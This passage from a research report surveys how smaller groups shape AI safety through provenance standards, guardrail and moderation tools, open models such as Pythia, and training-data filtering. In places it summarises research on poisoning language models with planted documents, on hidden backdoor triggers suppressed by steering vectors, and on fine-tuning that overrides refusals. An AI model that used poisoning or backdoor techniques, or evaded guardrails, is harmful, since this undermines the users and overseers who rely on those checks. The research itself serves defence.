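Anthropic made the most important revision. In October 2024, its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) still described the previous version as a public commitment not to train or deploy potentially catastrophic models without safeguards that kept the risk acceptable. Version 3.0 followed in February 2026, and Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reported that the company had dropped its pledge to pause development whenever its safeguards were inadequate and would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

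According to Zhu, Anthropic explained at length why it was loosening commitments that it had made alone, but said less about the details. Of the 86 material changes in version 3.0, 56 weakened, removed or relocated a commitment and only four strengthened one. Anthropic's account did not mention 27 of the 86, including the removal of a promise to keep a list of further capabilities that might need stronger safeguards.

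The first company to adopt METR's idea has now loosened the part it once considered most notable. The change is partly consistent with METR's 2023 proposal, which allowed a similar exception when rivals pressed ahead. But METR wanted the exception to be a last resort that the company would announce as an emergency. A developer that writes it into its ordinary policy is much freer to use it.

Anthropic kept the framework itself. METR's *Published company policies* page lists four versions after 3.0, beginning in April 2026. Anthropic also published a marked-up copy of every revision from version 2.2 onward except the one that produced 3.0. Zhu traced the revision from 3.0 to 3.1 and found that the marked-up copy showed all five material changes.

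The law now makes it harder to abandon frameworks. California's SB 53 requires large frontier developers to publish one and comply with it, with fines of up to $1 million for each violation. If they change it materially, they must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI also requires companies that sign it to have a framework. These rules still leave a lot of room for revision, because a company can justify a change in general terms without listing every commitment it has weakened. Zhu found no fall in unannounced changes after SB 53 took effect in January 2026, though he had only a few revisions to compare.

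METR's influence may therefore last longest through legislation, if the legal requirements came from its proposal. But SB 53 requires only large frontier developers to have a framework, so a smaller developer such as Cohere could withdraw its own without breaking that law.

### Adobe and signed records for images

Provenance metadata started with companies that had a commercial interest in trustworthy pictures. Adobe announced the Content Authenticity Initiative with the New York Times and Twitter in November 2019. In February 2021, Adobe, Microsoft, the BBC, the chip companies Arm and Intel, and the image-verification firm Truepic founded the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA). The initiative promotes provenance metadata and offers tools for it, while C2PA writes the technical standard. Adobe trains its own image generators but no general-purpose model near the frontier,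 so it counts as a non-frontier organisation.

Suppose someone uses an AI image generator to make a picture of a flooded street. A generator that follows the C2PA standard does roughly the following:

1. It writes a record of how it made the picture, including the fact that an AI model generated it.
2. It puts the image data through a hash function, which turns any input into a short string of characters. If someone changes even one pixel, the function will give a different string. The generator adds this string to the record.
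3. It signs the record with a private key that only the generator's owner holds. It also attaches a certificate, in which a recognised authority confirms who the signer is.
4. It stores the record, signature and certificate in the image file.

If the user then crops the picture in an editor that supports the standard, the editor adds a new signed record that refers to the old one, so the file can build up a history.

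To verify the picture, a program calculates the hash again and compares it with the one in the record. If they differ, someone has altered the picture since the last signature. The program then uses the public key in the certificate to check the signature, and checks that the certificate comes from a trusted authority. A successful check shows who signed the record and that the picture matches it, but a dishonest signer could still have signed a false record.

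The signed record is also easy to lose. A social network may discard the metadata when it shrinks an uploaded picture to save space, and a screenshot creates a new file without the original record. The picture of the flooded street would then have no sign of its origin, like an ordinary photograph from a phone without C2PA support. Even if the network kept the record, shrinking the picture would change its hash and the check would fail, unless the network signed a new record.

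Some developers put an invisible watermark in the image itself as well as attaching metadata, because the watermark can survive resizing. Viewers see a label only if the social network checks for the watermark or metadata and displays one, so an AI company can follow the standard fully and still have no effect on what people see.

### Whether Adobe caused the adoption

Large AI developers have taken an interest in the standard. Wang and colleagues found that eight of the 16 companies that signed the White House pledges made models that produce images, video or audio, and that six of those eight sat on C2PA's steering committee. The six must be Adobe, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, since the researchers describe the other two, Apple and Stability AI, as unaffiliated.

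All six companies earned all four points for labelling AI-made content. But Stability AI earned three without belonging to C2PA, while Apple earned none. A seat on the committee shows that a company wants a say in the standard, and the points show that it published evidence of labelling or of tools for detecting its own output. Neither shows how many of its images still have a working label when people see them.

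The White House pledge is a strong rival explanation for why Google and OpenAI joined C2PA's steering committee in 2024. In July 2023 the companies promised the government that they would develop ways of marking AI-made images and audio, and work with other firms and standards bodies on a technical framework. They may have joined to help keep that promise. Fear of fake images during the 2024 elections could have prompted both the pledge and the decision to join.

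The pledge explains why companies wanted a shared standard better than it explains why so many chose the one from Adobe and its partners. By 2023 that standard had been published and had several years of work behind it, so a company that needed to act quickly could adopt it instead of inventing another. Without that standard, the same companies would probably have marked their images anyway, but perhaps in ways that other firms' software could not read.

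Adobe also shares credit for the provenance standard with its co-founders, especially Microsoft, which was already working on provenance with news organisations. Microsoft acted mainly as a software and platform company, so the standard still came from outside frontier training, though from large firms with influence over the market. METR had no product to sell and no position in the industry, so Anthropic's acknowledgement of METR is a more striking example of a less powerful organisation influencing a frontier lab.

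Laws may soon make it harder to tell whether Adobe influenced a company's adoption of the C2PA provenance standard, because companies that adopt it from now on may be doing so to comply with California's AI Transparency Act. The best evidence of Adobe's influence would be firms that adopted the standard before any law required it and never signed the White House pledge.

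## What do freely shared safety tools do for those who deploy models?

A company that needs to stop people misusing its chatbot can save work by installing a guardrail that someone else has built, much as companies that needed to label AI-made images quickly could adopt the standard that Adobe and its partners had already written. A guardrail is software outside the main model that checks inputs, outputs or actions and can block them. Nvidia, IBM and a startup called Guardrails AI all offer free guardrails. Since 2025 a non-profit called ROOST (Robust Open Online Safety Tools) has also maintained free tools for the work that follows, such as reviewing what a guardrail has flagged.

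### What happens to a request

Suppose a small company runs a homework app for teenagers on another firm's language model, and a pupil asks the app how to lose ten kilos in two weeks. A typical guardrail handles the message in five steps:

1. It checks the input. Detectors look for problems such as a request about self-harm, or for personal details such as a phone number.
2. It looks up the company's policy on whatever the detectors found. It might mask a phone number but block a request for a crash diet.
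3. If the policy allows the message, the guardrail passes it to the language model.
4. It checks the output, because a model can give a harmful answer to an innocent question.
5. It shows the answer, blocks it or escalates the case to a person.

*OneShield* (DeLuca, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes an IBM system that keeps detection separate from policy. Some of its detectors classify a text, while others pick out personal information or compare the text with copyrighted and confidential documents. They run at once, so the check takes only as long as the slowest detector. A policy manager then determines how the system responds to the results. A hospital and a bank could therefore use the same detectors under different rules.

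The free tools cover different parts of this process. With Nvidia's NeMo Guardrails, developers write rules that keep a conversation on permitted subjects. The software converts each message into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then finds the most similar examples the developers have stored. DeLuca and colleagues, who built a competing system, point out that this works only as well as the stored examples. With Guardrails AI's software, the deployer writes a specification of acceptable output, called RAIL (unrelated to the licences of the same name), and wraps the checks around the call to the model. IBM's Granite Guardian is a family of open-weight models trained to recognise a list of risks in prompts and answers, so a deployer could use one as a detector inside a larger guardrail.

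None of these tools changes the main model, so a deployer's checks stay in place when the supplier updates the model without warning. But people who download an open-weight model can still run it without a guardrail.

### Fixed categories and written policies

Most commercial guardrails use classifiers with fixed categories, such as violence or harassment. To build one, people label thousands of examples as safe or unsafe and train a model to tell them apart. As OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) explains, the classifier is never given the policy that the labellers followed and has to infer it from their labels. If the homework app's owner decided to allow questions about doctor-prescribed diets, someone would have to label new examples and retrain the classifier.

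OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard, a pair of open-weight models released in October 2025, takes a policy written by the deployer along with the text to be checked, and returns a decision with its reasoning. The app's owner could change the rule on diets by editing a paragraph. A gaming forum could ban discussion of cheating, which few ready-made classifiers would cover.

This flexibility takes more time and money. *No Free Lunch With Guardrails* (Kumar, Birur and colleagues, 2025) estimates that guardrails using a language model as a judge are typically five to ten times slower than classifiers. OpenAI also accepts that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good examples can still be more accurate. For subjects such as biology and self-harm, it runs a small, fast classifier on everything and sends only what the classifier flags to a slower reasoning model. Even so, safety reasoning has used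 as much as 16% of the total computing power in some of OpenAI's recent launches. A small company could copy this arrangement but probably couldn't afford as much computing power.

Newer models may reduce the difference in speed. PolicyLM, from the safety company Musubi, also reads a written policy, but it returns a score between 0 and 1 for each category instead of writing out its reasoning. According to *Welcoming Musubi's PolicyLM, and a Guide to Choosing Open Safety Models* (Ponak, Hunsberger and Jonak, 2026), this makes it fast enough for live chat.

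In OpenAI's own tests, gpt-oss-safeguard was more accurate than gpt-5-thinking, one of OpenAI's general models, at applying several policies at once. It did slightly worse on ToxicChat, a public set of real questions to a chatbot. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-safeguard technical report* (2025) also includes safety tests, but these are of little help to deployers because they cover use as a chatbot, which OpenAI advises against. Deployers would still have to test the model on their own policies.

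### Why most blocks can be mistakes

When harmful requests are rare, even an accurate filter can be wrong most of the times it blocks something. Take an invented service that receives one million requests, of which 1,000 are harmful. Its filter catches 95% of the harmful requests and wrongly flags 2% of the rest. It therefore stops 950 harmful requests and 19,980 harmless ones, and the share of its blocks that are correct is:

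950 ÷ (950 + 19,980) = 4.5%

The filter also lets 50 harmful requests through. Reviewing every blocked request for 30 seconds each would take one person about 174 hours.

The service could look for a filter that raises fewer false alarms, or have a slower model check everything the first filter flags. Suppose that, of those requests, the second model also flags 90% of the harmful ones and 5% of the harmless ones.

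| Arrangement | Harmful requests stopped | Harmless requests stopped | Correct blocks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original filter | 950 | 19,980 | 4.5% |
| Filter that wrongly flags 0.1% | 950 | 999 | 48.7% |
| Original filter, then a second check | 855 | 999 | 46.1% |

The second model reads only about 2% of the traffic, which makes this arrangement affordable. But it lets through 95 harmful requests that the first filter had caught. It might do worse in practice than these figures suggest, because the harmless requests it sees are the ones the first filter wrongly flagged.

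On some services, harmful content may be even rarer than one item in a thousand. In *How Becoming a Founding Partner of a New Open-Source Initiative Is Key*, the games platform Roblox reports finding violations in only 0.01% of the content users uploaded in the last quarter of 2024. If one request in ten thousand were harmful, fewer than 0.5% of the original filter's blocks would be correct.

False alarms also affect some users more than others. In 1996, people in the English town of Scunthorpe could not sign up for AOL because the town's name contains an obscenity that its profanity filter blocked. Modern classifiers are less crude, but they can still misclassify a medical or legal question as harmful.

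Kumar and colleagues tested guardrails for such mistakes. They combined several kinds of attack with harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones, then measured which attacks each guardrail missed, which harmless prompts it blocked and how much delay it added. They concluded that stronger security often makes a guardrail less usable. All five researchers work for Enkrypt AI, which sells guardrails, and they tested its product alongside those of Microsoft, Amazon, OpenAI and Guardrails AI. The study is therefore a weak basis for choosing among these products, though the trade-off between missing attacks and blocking harmless prompts exists regardless of who measures it.

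Kolla and colleagues (2024) tested language models as moderators on real-world data. The models were good at recognising acceptable content but caught as few as 43.1% of violations. A deployer who looked only at overall accuracy could easily miss that weakness, since most content is acceptable.

Replacing a guardrail's classifier with a better one can reduce false alarms without missing more harm. The "no free lunch" hypothesis, that any reduction in missed harm must make a guardrail less useful or harder to use, is therefore too broad. It is generally true when a deployer makes one classifier stricter.

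OpenAI reported an improvement of this kind in November 2026, when it released a free classifier for child sexual abuse material (CSAM). It estimated that the classifier would flag 48% fewer images than the company's existing tool while finding about the same number of abusive ones. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Releases Free CSAM Detection Tool and ChatGPT Warnings* (2026) also gives OpenAI's estimate that flagged images were about twice as likely to be abusive. This follows from the first estimate, because the classifier would find about the same number of abusive images among about half as many flagged images.

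Neither estimate shows what share of the flags were correct. The AI media company fal, an early tester, reported that its reviewers confirmed 72% of the high-confidence flags as previously unknown CSAM. That is far higher than the invented filter's 4.5%, but it excludes lower-confidence flags. Another tester, invideo AI, reported that one in four flagged cases led to a ban. We can't compare this figure directly with fal's, because a company may ban a user for other reasons or decide that a correct flag doesn't justify a ban.

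### Why Discord and others founded ROOST

A small company may lack both the staff and the software to review the cases its guardrail escalates. ROOST was founded to supply the software. It launched at the AI Action Summit in Paris in February 2025 with $27 million from Google, OpenAI, Discord, Roblox and others, according to Platformer's *An overdue idea for making the internet safer just got the funding* (2025).

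Discord once relied for this work on Smyte, a startup that scanned other companies' platforms for spam and abuse. Twitter bought Smyte in 2018 and cut off Smyte's customers 30 minutes after announcing the deal, so Discord had to build its own safety tools. Its chief legal officer, Clint Smith, told Platformer that Snap, Reddit and others had already built the same tools, but only for themselves.

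Roblox had a different reason to want better tools and a better reputation. Engadget's *Roblox, Discord, OpenAI and Google found new child safety group* cites a 2024 Bloomberg Businessweek report that the platform, which is popular with children, had a "pedophile problem". Several large social networks, including Meta's, were not on the list of partners.

ROOST concentrates its own work on two tools, Osprey and Coop, and leaves each platform to write its own rules. It helps other organisations release their detection models through a forum called the ROOST Model Community, but doesn't create new ones itself.

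### Osprey and Coop

Osprey is a rules engine that Discord built and donated to ROOST. It checks events such as log-ins and posts against rules written by a platform's safety staff. Discord's engineers spent months separating it from the company's internal systems, according to Discord's *How ROOST is Advancing Online Safety*.

ROOST's (2026) case study of the social network Bluesky is the fullest account of what Osprey does for another platform. Bluesky grew from about 15 million users in November 2024 to 39 million in September 2025. Its analysts use Osprey to write new rules themselves, whereas under the old system they had to ask an engineer to change the code. One rule of about 20 lines labels an account as a spammer if it is new, comes from a country on a high-risk list and uses a web domain known for T-shirt spam.

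Using Osprey, Bluesky's staff now write 22 rules a month, up from 13, and the rules trigger more than 100,000 enforcement actions a day. Bluesky also expects to save about $70,000 a year on data storage. These figures show that staff use Osprey heavily and that it is cheaper to run, but they don't measure whether users see less spam or how many of the enforcement actions are mistakes.

Coop is a review console based on software that ROOST acquired from the company Cove. It sorts flagged cases into queues, shows reviewers the context and sends reports of CSAM to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC), which collects them in the United States. In May 2026, ROOST acknowledged that Coop was still complicated to run and that ROOST had not yet hired any full-time engineers for its development team. ROOST released version 1.0 in June, partly to make Coop easier for small teams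 to install.

The messaging app Kyodo now runs Coop for $260 a month with six reviewers. They reviewed about 5,600 cases in one week and sent NCMEC 19 reports in under two weeks. ROOST's *Coop for Kyodo* (2026) claims that the threats to children in these reports would otherwise have gone undetected. That is hard to verify, because Kyodo was already sending reports by hand and ROOST doesn't say how many. The time saved is easier to believe, since Kyodo's chief executive described the old process as "absolutely horrible".

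Coop may also improve the reports themselves. More than 8% of the reports that technology companies sent NCMEC in 2024 contained too little information to show where the offence happened or which police force should investigate. ROOST worked with NCMEC on the fields Coop includes by default. Like developers filling in Hugging Face's model card form, safety teams may readily supply facts they already have.

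Even a large increase in reports would not show that children were safer. ROOST itself warns that reports may rise as more companies get detection tools, whether or not there is more abuse.

ROOST can name several organisations that use its tools, which is better evidence of adoption than downloads. Its website listed Bluesky, Discord and the messaging network Matrix as Osprey users in October 2026. Bluesky also uses Coop, according to AT Protocol's *Off Protocol Episode 9*. Discord claims that more than 360 million users are on platforms that use open-source safety tools, but it doesn't break the figure down. The figure measures the size of the platforms, not how many people the tools have protected.

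### Models and policies from OpenAI

OpenAI spent months working with ROOST on gpt-oss-safeguard before releasing it. ROOST helped identify what developers needed, tested the model and worked on its documentation. Discord and two smaller companies, SafetyKit and Tomoro, also tested it early.

ROOST and OpenAI describe the open-weight model differently. ROOST's *A new milestone for open source safety infrastructure and transparency* calls it a core component of OpenAI's own safety system. OpenAI more cautiously describes it as an open-weight version of an approach used in its internal tool, Safety Reasoner. OpenAI is better placed to know, so outsiders can probably study the method OpenAI uses to check its products, but not the exact model.

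A model that can apply any policy still leaves a small company with the job of writing one. In March 2026 OpenAI released ready-made policies for protecting teenagers, which deployers can give to gpt-oss-safeguard or a similar model. They cover six subjects:

- graphic violence
- graphic sexual content
- harmful body ideals and behaviour
- dangerous activities and challenges
- romantic or violent roleplay
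- age-restricted goods and services.

The homework app in the earlier example could use the policy on body ideals unchanged. OpenAI's *Helping developers build safer AI experiences for teens* (2026) calls the policies a starting point and acknowledges that they leave out some of OpenAI's internal rules. Deployers are free to rewrite them, but those without a child-safety expert will probably keep most of the wording. OpenAI could then end up deciding what many other companies' products block, even though those companies nominally chose their own rules.

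Common Sense Media, a non-profit that reviews media for families, and a group called everyone.ai advised OpenAI on what the policies should cover and how to handle borderline cases. everyone.ai then wrote another policy itself, on risks such as teenagers relying too much on a chatbot. OpenAI's announcement names no company that has adopted the six policies, so their effect on products is unknown.

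### Roblox's three models

Later in 2026 Roblox contributed three models to the ROOST Model Community. It already used versions of them on its own platform. One detects people asking for or giving out personal information. It is meant to flag a question such as "What school do you go to?", which may be a warning sign even though it contains no personal information.

Another model, Sentinel, looks for signs of grooming that build up over many messages. It compares a user's recent messages with examples of ordinary chat and of chat that moderators removed for endangering children, then adds up the weak signals. The third model detects rule-breaking in voice chat in 30 languages.

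The published performance figures are Roblox's own. PocketGamer.biz's *Roblox open-sources three safety models through ROOST* reports that the voice model catches 61% of violations while wrongly flagging 1% of acceptable speech. At those rates, fewer than 6% of the model's flags would be correct if one clip in a thousand broke the rules, and about 87% would be correct if one in ten did. A platform therefore needs to know how common violations are in its own voice chat before it can tell whether the model is useful.

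Roblox reports that early detection with Sentinel accounted for nearly 70% of the child-endangerment cases it found in the year to August 2026. The figure covers only cases that Roblox found, so it can't show how many Sentinel missed. Other platforms may get different results because they have to supply Sentinel with examples from their own chats.

The personal-information model's F1 score rose from 63.41 to 90.52. This score combines the share of cases a model catches with the share of its flags that are correct. Roblox also released a set of invented conversations for testing such models, so other developers can make their own comparisons.

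There is less evidence about who uses Roblox's models than about who uses Osprey. When Roblox helped found ROOST in 2025, it said that people had downloaded an earlier version of its voice model nearly 22,000 times. That count does not show how many of those people, if any, ran the model on a live service rather than trying it once.

### Influence in both directions

Feedback and contributions from outside users have changed some of these tools. After feedback from the ROOST community, Roblox made Sentinel easier to install and added a way for reviewers to see why it had flagged a case. Discord brought the version of Osprey that outside contributors had improved back into its own systems. ROOST's *Introducing Osprey V1.0* quotes Discord's head of product policy as saying the change had already streamlined the company's investigations.

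ROOST may have influenced OpenAI too. *Why AI ‘Model Cards’ Are an Urgent Necessity for Child Safety* (François, Mitchell and colleagues, 2026) called for developers to publish model cards for child-safety classifiers. Two of ROOST's leaders wrote it with three researchers from Hugging Face and Cornell University. The article appeared in April, and seven months later OpenAI published a model card with its CSAM classifier. ROOST's *More Ways to Protect Children with Coop and a Milestone for Transparency* (2026) describes the card as the first for any classifier of this kind.

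The card gives results by age, race and sex, and reports weaker performance on images of the youngest children. It also lists what OpenAI has not tested, such as video. Safety teams need this kind of information to estimate how many flagged images they will have to review.

The timing fits ROOST's claim that it had some influence, and the two organisations were working together to connect the classifier to Coop. Coop also displays a model card for every outside tool it includes, even if the fields are empty, so publishing nothing would have left a visible gap. But OpenAI regularly publishes similar documents with its models and might have done so anyway. Stronger evidence would be an acknowledgement from OpenAI, like the one Anthropic gave METR, or earlier drafts that changed after ROOST commented.

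OpenAI also relies on ROOST to reach small platforms. OpenAI gives its classifier only to organisations that can review flagged images and report them to NCMEC, and ROOST says Coop is the only free tool that does both. Without Coop, a small platform might have to pay for other software before it could use OpenAI's free classifier.

The CSAM classifier is free but runs on OpenAI's servers, so OpenAI could withdraw it, much as Twitter did with Smyte. Anyone who has downloaded gpt-oss-safeguard can keep running it whatever OpenAI does next. There is a good reason not to make the classifier downloadable too, since abusers with their own copy could test which images it fails to detect.

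## How far does AI safety research rest on open models and software from smaller groups?

A company can install a guardrail using only a model's inputs and outputs, but researchers who want to know why a model gives harmful answers, or whether its safety training will last, need the model itself. The weights let them examine its internal calculations and fine-tune it to see whether its refusals survive. The training data lets them check whether an answer repeats text from that data. Intermediate checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved during training, show when a behaviour first appeared.

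A developer that only sells access to its model over the internet provides none of this. Many such services also hide the probabilities the model gives to possible answers, which many standard tests require, according to *Lessons from the Trenches on Reproducible Evaluation of Language Models* (Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2024). Running large sets of tests through these services is also expensive, which affects independent researchers most. If a developer never releases a model at all, the only scores available are the ones it chooses to publish.

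Outsiders sometimes have to attack a model to learn basic facts about it. In its paper on the Jurassic-1 model, AI21 Labs discussed the Pile, a public collection of English text, but did not say it had trained the model on that text. Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2023) report in *Pythia* that they found this out by extracting training data through the model's public interface. Jurassic-1's developers then confirmed it privately.

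### What EleutherAI built

EleutherAI, the research group behind GPT-J, makes software and models for researchers who lack this access. Its Language Model Evaluation Harness runs standard tests on language models. Users choose the tests, and the software supplies default settings so that different teams can run each one the same way.

Those settings can matter as much as the choice of model. Mistral's Mixtral-8x7B scored 57% on a set of science questions when the software compared the probabilities the model assigned to each full answer, and 81% when the prompt listed lettered options. EleutherAI's own GPT-NeoX-20B did worse with the lettered options, falling from 38% to 27%. A developer could therefore improve its model's position in a comparison just by choosing the prompt, and the same method would work on a safety test. Biderman and colleagues complain that developers in effect "grade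 their own homework". Shared software makes developers' results easier to check, but only for models that outsiders can run.

Pythia, released in 2023, is a set of 16 language models that EleutherAI built for research, in eight sizes from 70 million to 12 billion parameters. EleutherAI trained each size twice, once on the Pile and once on a version without near-duplicates. The eight models trained on each version received the same text in the same order. EleutherAI published 154 checkpoints per model and a tool that reconstructs exactly what the model received at each training step. Other open models had far fewer checkpoints, with eight for BLOOM and two for Meta's OPT.

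Biderman and colleagues used Pythia to test how training data affects gender bias. They retrained models from a late checkpoint after changing most of the pronouns in the remaining text to feminine ones. The retrained models showed less bias on a targeted benchmark. Outsiders could not run this experiment on a closed model without the developer's help, because it needs the checkpoint, the remaining data and the training code.

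At least one frontier developer has used Pythia in its own safety research. Anthropic worked with the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, and the Alan Turing Institute on a study of malicious documents planted in training data. The study, *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando et al., 2025), found that it takes about as many such documents to compromise a larger model as a smaller one. The team trained its own models for the main experiments. For a second set of experiments, it resumed training from Pythia's checkpoints because repeating full training runs for every variation would have cost too much. In the paper, the team thanks EleutherAI for enabling the research.

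Anthropic could presumably have used checkpoints of its own models instead of Pythia's, but its partners would then have needed access to them, and other researchers could not have repeated the work. Using Pythia probably affected the study's openness more than Anthropic's ability to do it.

The study also fine-tuned Meta's Llama 3.1 and OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo. Safety researchers can get weights from large companies and can do limited fine-tuning on some closed models. Smaller groups matter more as a source of training data and checkpoints. The Allen Institute for AI, for example, has released its Dolma dataset as well as its OLMo models.

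### Removing dangerous material before training

EleutherAI has also used its own models to develop a safeguard. Fine-tuning can override a model's training to refuse harmful requests, so in *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested whether leaving dangerous material out of the training data works better. The team came mainly from EleutherAI and the UK AI Security Institute.

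Their filter first searched every document for terms associated with biological threats. More than 90% of documents passed at this stage. A small classifier could then check the rest, so that an ordinary biology article would not be removed for a few suspicious words. Filtering took less than 1% of the computing power used for training. The researchers trained 6.9-billion-parameter models with the same design as one of the Pythia models on filtered and unfiltered data.

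The filtered models did much worse than the unfiltered model on questions used as a proxy for dangerous biological knowledge, and about as well on unrelated tests. They also withstood up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on biothreat-related text, more than ten times as much as models with the best existing safeguards added after training.

A filtered model can still use dangerous information that someone puts in the prompt or that a search tool retrieves. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works for precise facts but not for general tendencies such as toxic language, because other researchers had little success filtering out such tendencies. They also acknowledge that 10,000 steps of fine-tuning is not much for a determined attacker, although good data for it may be hard to get.

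It is unclear whether this work influenced frontier developers. O'Brien and colleagues note that several of them, including OpenAI and Anthropic, mentioned filtering their training data at about the same time. None gave precise details of what it had removed or how it had checked the results, so nobody can look for the shared arbitrary choices that would suggest copying. EleutherAI's clearer contribution was to publish its code and models, which lets other researchers test the method, though it withheld the dangerous text it had filtered out.

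The project also depended on larger organisations. CoreWeave, a cloud-computing company, donated the processors for developing the filters, and Meta's Llama 3.3 generated the list of search terms.

### Who writes safety research

In studies that count papers, frontier developers account for a large share of safety research, though how large depends on the counting rule. Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025), in *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, compared five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) with six American universities. They collected 9,439 papers on generative AI from January 2020 to March 2025 and used an OpenAI model to pick out 1,178 on safety and reliability. Strauss and colleagues (2026) published a peer-reviewed version based on the same papers.

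The universities had 795 of the safety papers and the companies 383, or about a third. The researchers then divided the credit for each paper by authorship, so that a paper with two OpenAI authors out of four counted as half a paper for OpenAI. Counted this way, the universities had 438 and the companies 255, or 37%. Both counts understate the companies' influence, because Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each received far more citations for safety research than any of the six universities.

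This comparison leaves out non-profits and smaller companies. A paper written entirely at EleutherAI would not appear in it at all.

*How much of ML research is about AI safety*, a post on the forum LessWrong, includes non-profits in its count. About 600 of the roughly 2,300 safety papers it examined had a verified link to a safety organisation or funder on its list. If each paper is credited to one main organisation, MATS, a fellowship programme that pairs new researchers with mentors, comes first with 48 papers, followed by the Canadian research institute Mila with 46 and Google DeepMind with 42. If every affiliation counts, Google DeepMind leads with 107, followed by OpenAI with 74 and Anthropic with 51.

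The order changes because staff at frontier developers often mentor or co-write work that other organisations lead. A commenter on *What holds AI safety together*, a study of co-authorship in 200 papers, pointed out that universities could also look more central than they are, because non-profit fellowships borrow mentors from other institutions.

Most safety papers now come from outside the dedicated safety organisations. In 2019, five of the nine safety papers in the LessWrong data were linked to an organisation or funder on the list, compared with 150 of 954 in the part of 2026 that the data covers. Many researchers without such links probably have no special access to frontier models, so they need open ones more.

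There is much less research on how companies use AI after release. Strauss and colleagues found only four papers on moderation and filtering in their database, even though many deployers rely on both. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (2026) reviewed 161 studies, of which 87% involved academics and about 20% had an author from industry. Most of these studies asked people about their work rather than observing it or running experiments.

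None of these counts shows which models the researchers used. A better way to measure dependence on smaller groups would be to sample safety papers and list the models, datasets and software in each methods section.

### Who supplies the open models

Download figures show which open models people choose, but not what they use them for. In *Economies of Open Intelligence*, Longpre, Akiki and colleagues (2025) analysed 2.2 billion downloads from Hugging Face between June 2020 and August 2025. They counted at most one download of a model per user per day. For some comparisons, they also excluded downloads of models more than a year old, because automated software keeps fetching old models that nobody is really using.

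The table shows who had uploaded the most popular models, as a share of those models' downloads.

| Type of developer | Up to 2022 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Companies | 69.2% | 37.0% |
| Individual users | 16.5% | 38.7% |
| Online communities | 0.0% | 9.6% |
| Universities | 9.6% | 9.2% |
| Non-profits | 4.7% | 5.4% |

Companies no longer account for most downloads, but that shift overstates how independent other developers have become, because many uploads are repackaged company models. Three groups of repackagers accounted for over 22% of downloads of models created in the year to August 2025. DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen team accounted for another 14%, which helped Chinese developers (17.1%) overtake American ones (15.8%).

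Non-profits supply only about one download in twenty, but download counts are a poor measure of their value to safety research, because a single checkpoint can support an important experiment and a popular image generator may contribute nothing. Non-profits that publish their training data are also becoming more unusual. The share of downloads going to models with publicly available training data fell from 79.3% in 2022 to 39.8% in 2025. Researchers now have more open models to choose from, but a smaller share of the popular ones would let them repeat an experiment like the one on pronouns.

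### Whether findings on small models hold for large ones

The main objection to relying on these models is that they are too small. Pythia's largest model has 12 billion parameters and dates from 2023. If a dangerous behaviour appears only in much larger models, or only after kinds of training that Pythia never had, researchers could study Pythia for years without finding it.

Upadhyay, Bandi and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, propose a law to reduce this problem. Any company that releases a frontier model would have to release, within three months, a small "analog" with between 0.5% and 5% of the frontier model's parameters. The company would train the analog on the same data with the same objectives, then train it further to imitate the larger model. Outsiders could develop safety methods on the analog, and the company could apply them to the original. They put the direct cost of an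 analog with 8 billion parameters at $92,759, about 0.1% of the cost of training a frontier model.

All four authors work at Martian, a small AI company, and firms like theirs would get free research models under such a law. That is a reason to look closely at their evidence, especially since one of them also co-wrote the paper reporting one of the two main experiments they cite.

Both experiments used steering vectors, which are lists of numbers that researchers add to a model's internal calculations to change its behaviour. In the Martian co-author's experiment, researchers planted a hidden trigger that made models misbehave. They found a vector that suppressed the misbehaviour in a model with 0.5 billion parameters, then translated it for models with 1.5 and 3 billion. In these larger models, the trigger went from working almost every time to working less than 5% of the time. In the other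 experiment, vectors from Llama models with 1 or 3 billion parameters were used in a Llama model with 8 billion, where they had almost the same effect as vectors made for it.

These are successes, but the proposal needs methods to transfer across a much wider gap in model size. A frontier model is 20 to 200 times larger than an analog with 0.5% to 5% of its parameters, while the steering experiments covered at most an eightfold difference.

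Some other findings have held across wider gaps in model size. Souly and colleagues got similar results in models from 600 million to 13 billion parameters, a roughly 22-fold range. O'Brien and colleagues found that filtering worked at 6.9 billion parameters, and an earlier experiment had found the same in models no larger than 500 million. These results are encouraging, but even a model with 13 billion parameters is far smaller than frontier models.

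Pythia also provides evidence against relying on small models. Biderman and colleagues tested whether models answer questions better when the relevant terms appear more often in the training data. A clear link emerged about 45% of the way through training, but only in models with at least 2.8 billion parameters. Researchers with only the smaller models would probably have concluded that the link did not exist.

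This result also weakens one of the arguments for analogs. Upadhyay and colleagues argue that capabilities grow smoothly with size, so what works in a small model should have predictable effects in a large one. But average performance can improve smoothly while a particular behaviour appears suddenly. The researchers accept that some behaviours may exist only at frontier scale and that research on transfer is at an early stage.

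A technique can also fail when another team tries it on a larger scale, though scale is not clearly the cause. In a small trial, Anthropic had some success training a model on false documents to displace dangerous knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues tried something similar and found that it gave no benefit beyond filtering and often made their filtered models better at the questions they were supposed to fail. They suspect that their false documents were poorly designed.

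An analog would be a better stand-in for a frontier model than Pythia is, because it would share the larger model's data and much of its training. But the proposal would require only a general description of that data and no intermediate checkpoints, so researchers studying how a behaviour develops would still need models like Pythia and OLMo.

Some findings from small models are more useful than others for judging frontier models. An attack that works on a small model gives a frontier developer good reason to test its own models for the same weakness, but if a small model shows no sign of deceiving its users, that is very little reassurance about a model a hundred times larger. Only frontier developers can routinely check which findings carry over, and it would help outside researchers if they published the ones that don't as well as the ones that do.

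## What safeguards do companies add when they build on another firm's model?

A company that builds a product on another firm's model usually can't change the model, but it decides what the model can access. This matters most for agents, AI systems that carry out tasks by operating other software, for example to send emails or fill in web forms. An agent can do harm directly, whereas a chatbot's wrong answer does harm only if someone acts on it.

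Besides installing guardrail software, a deployer can make choices about:

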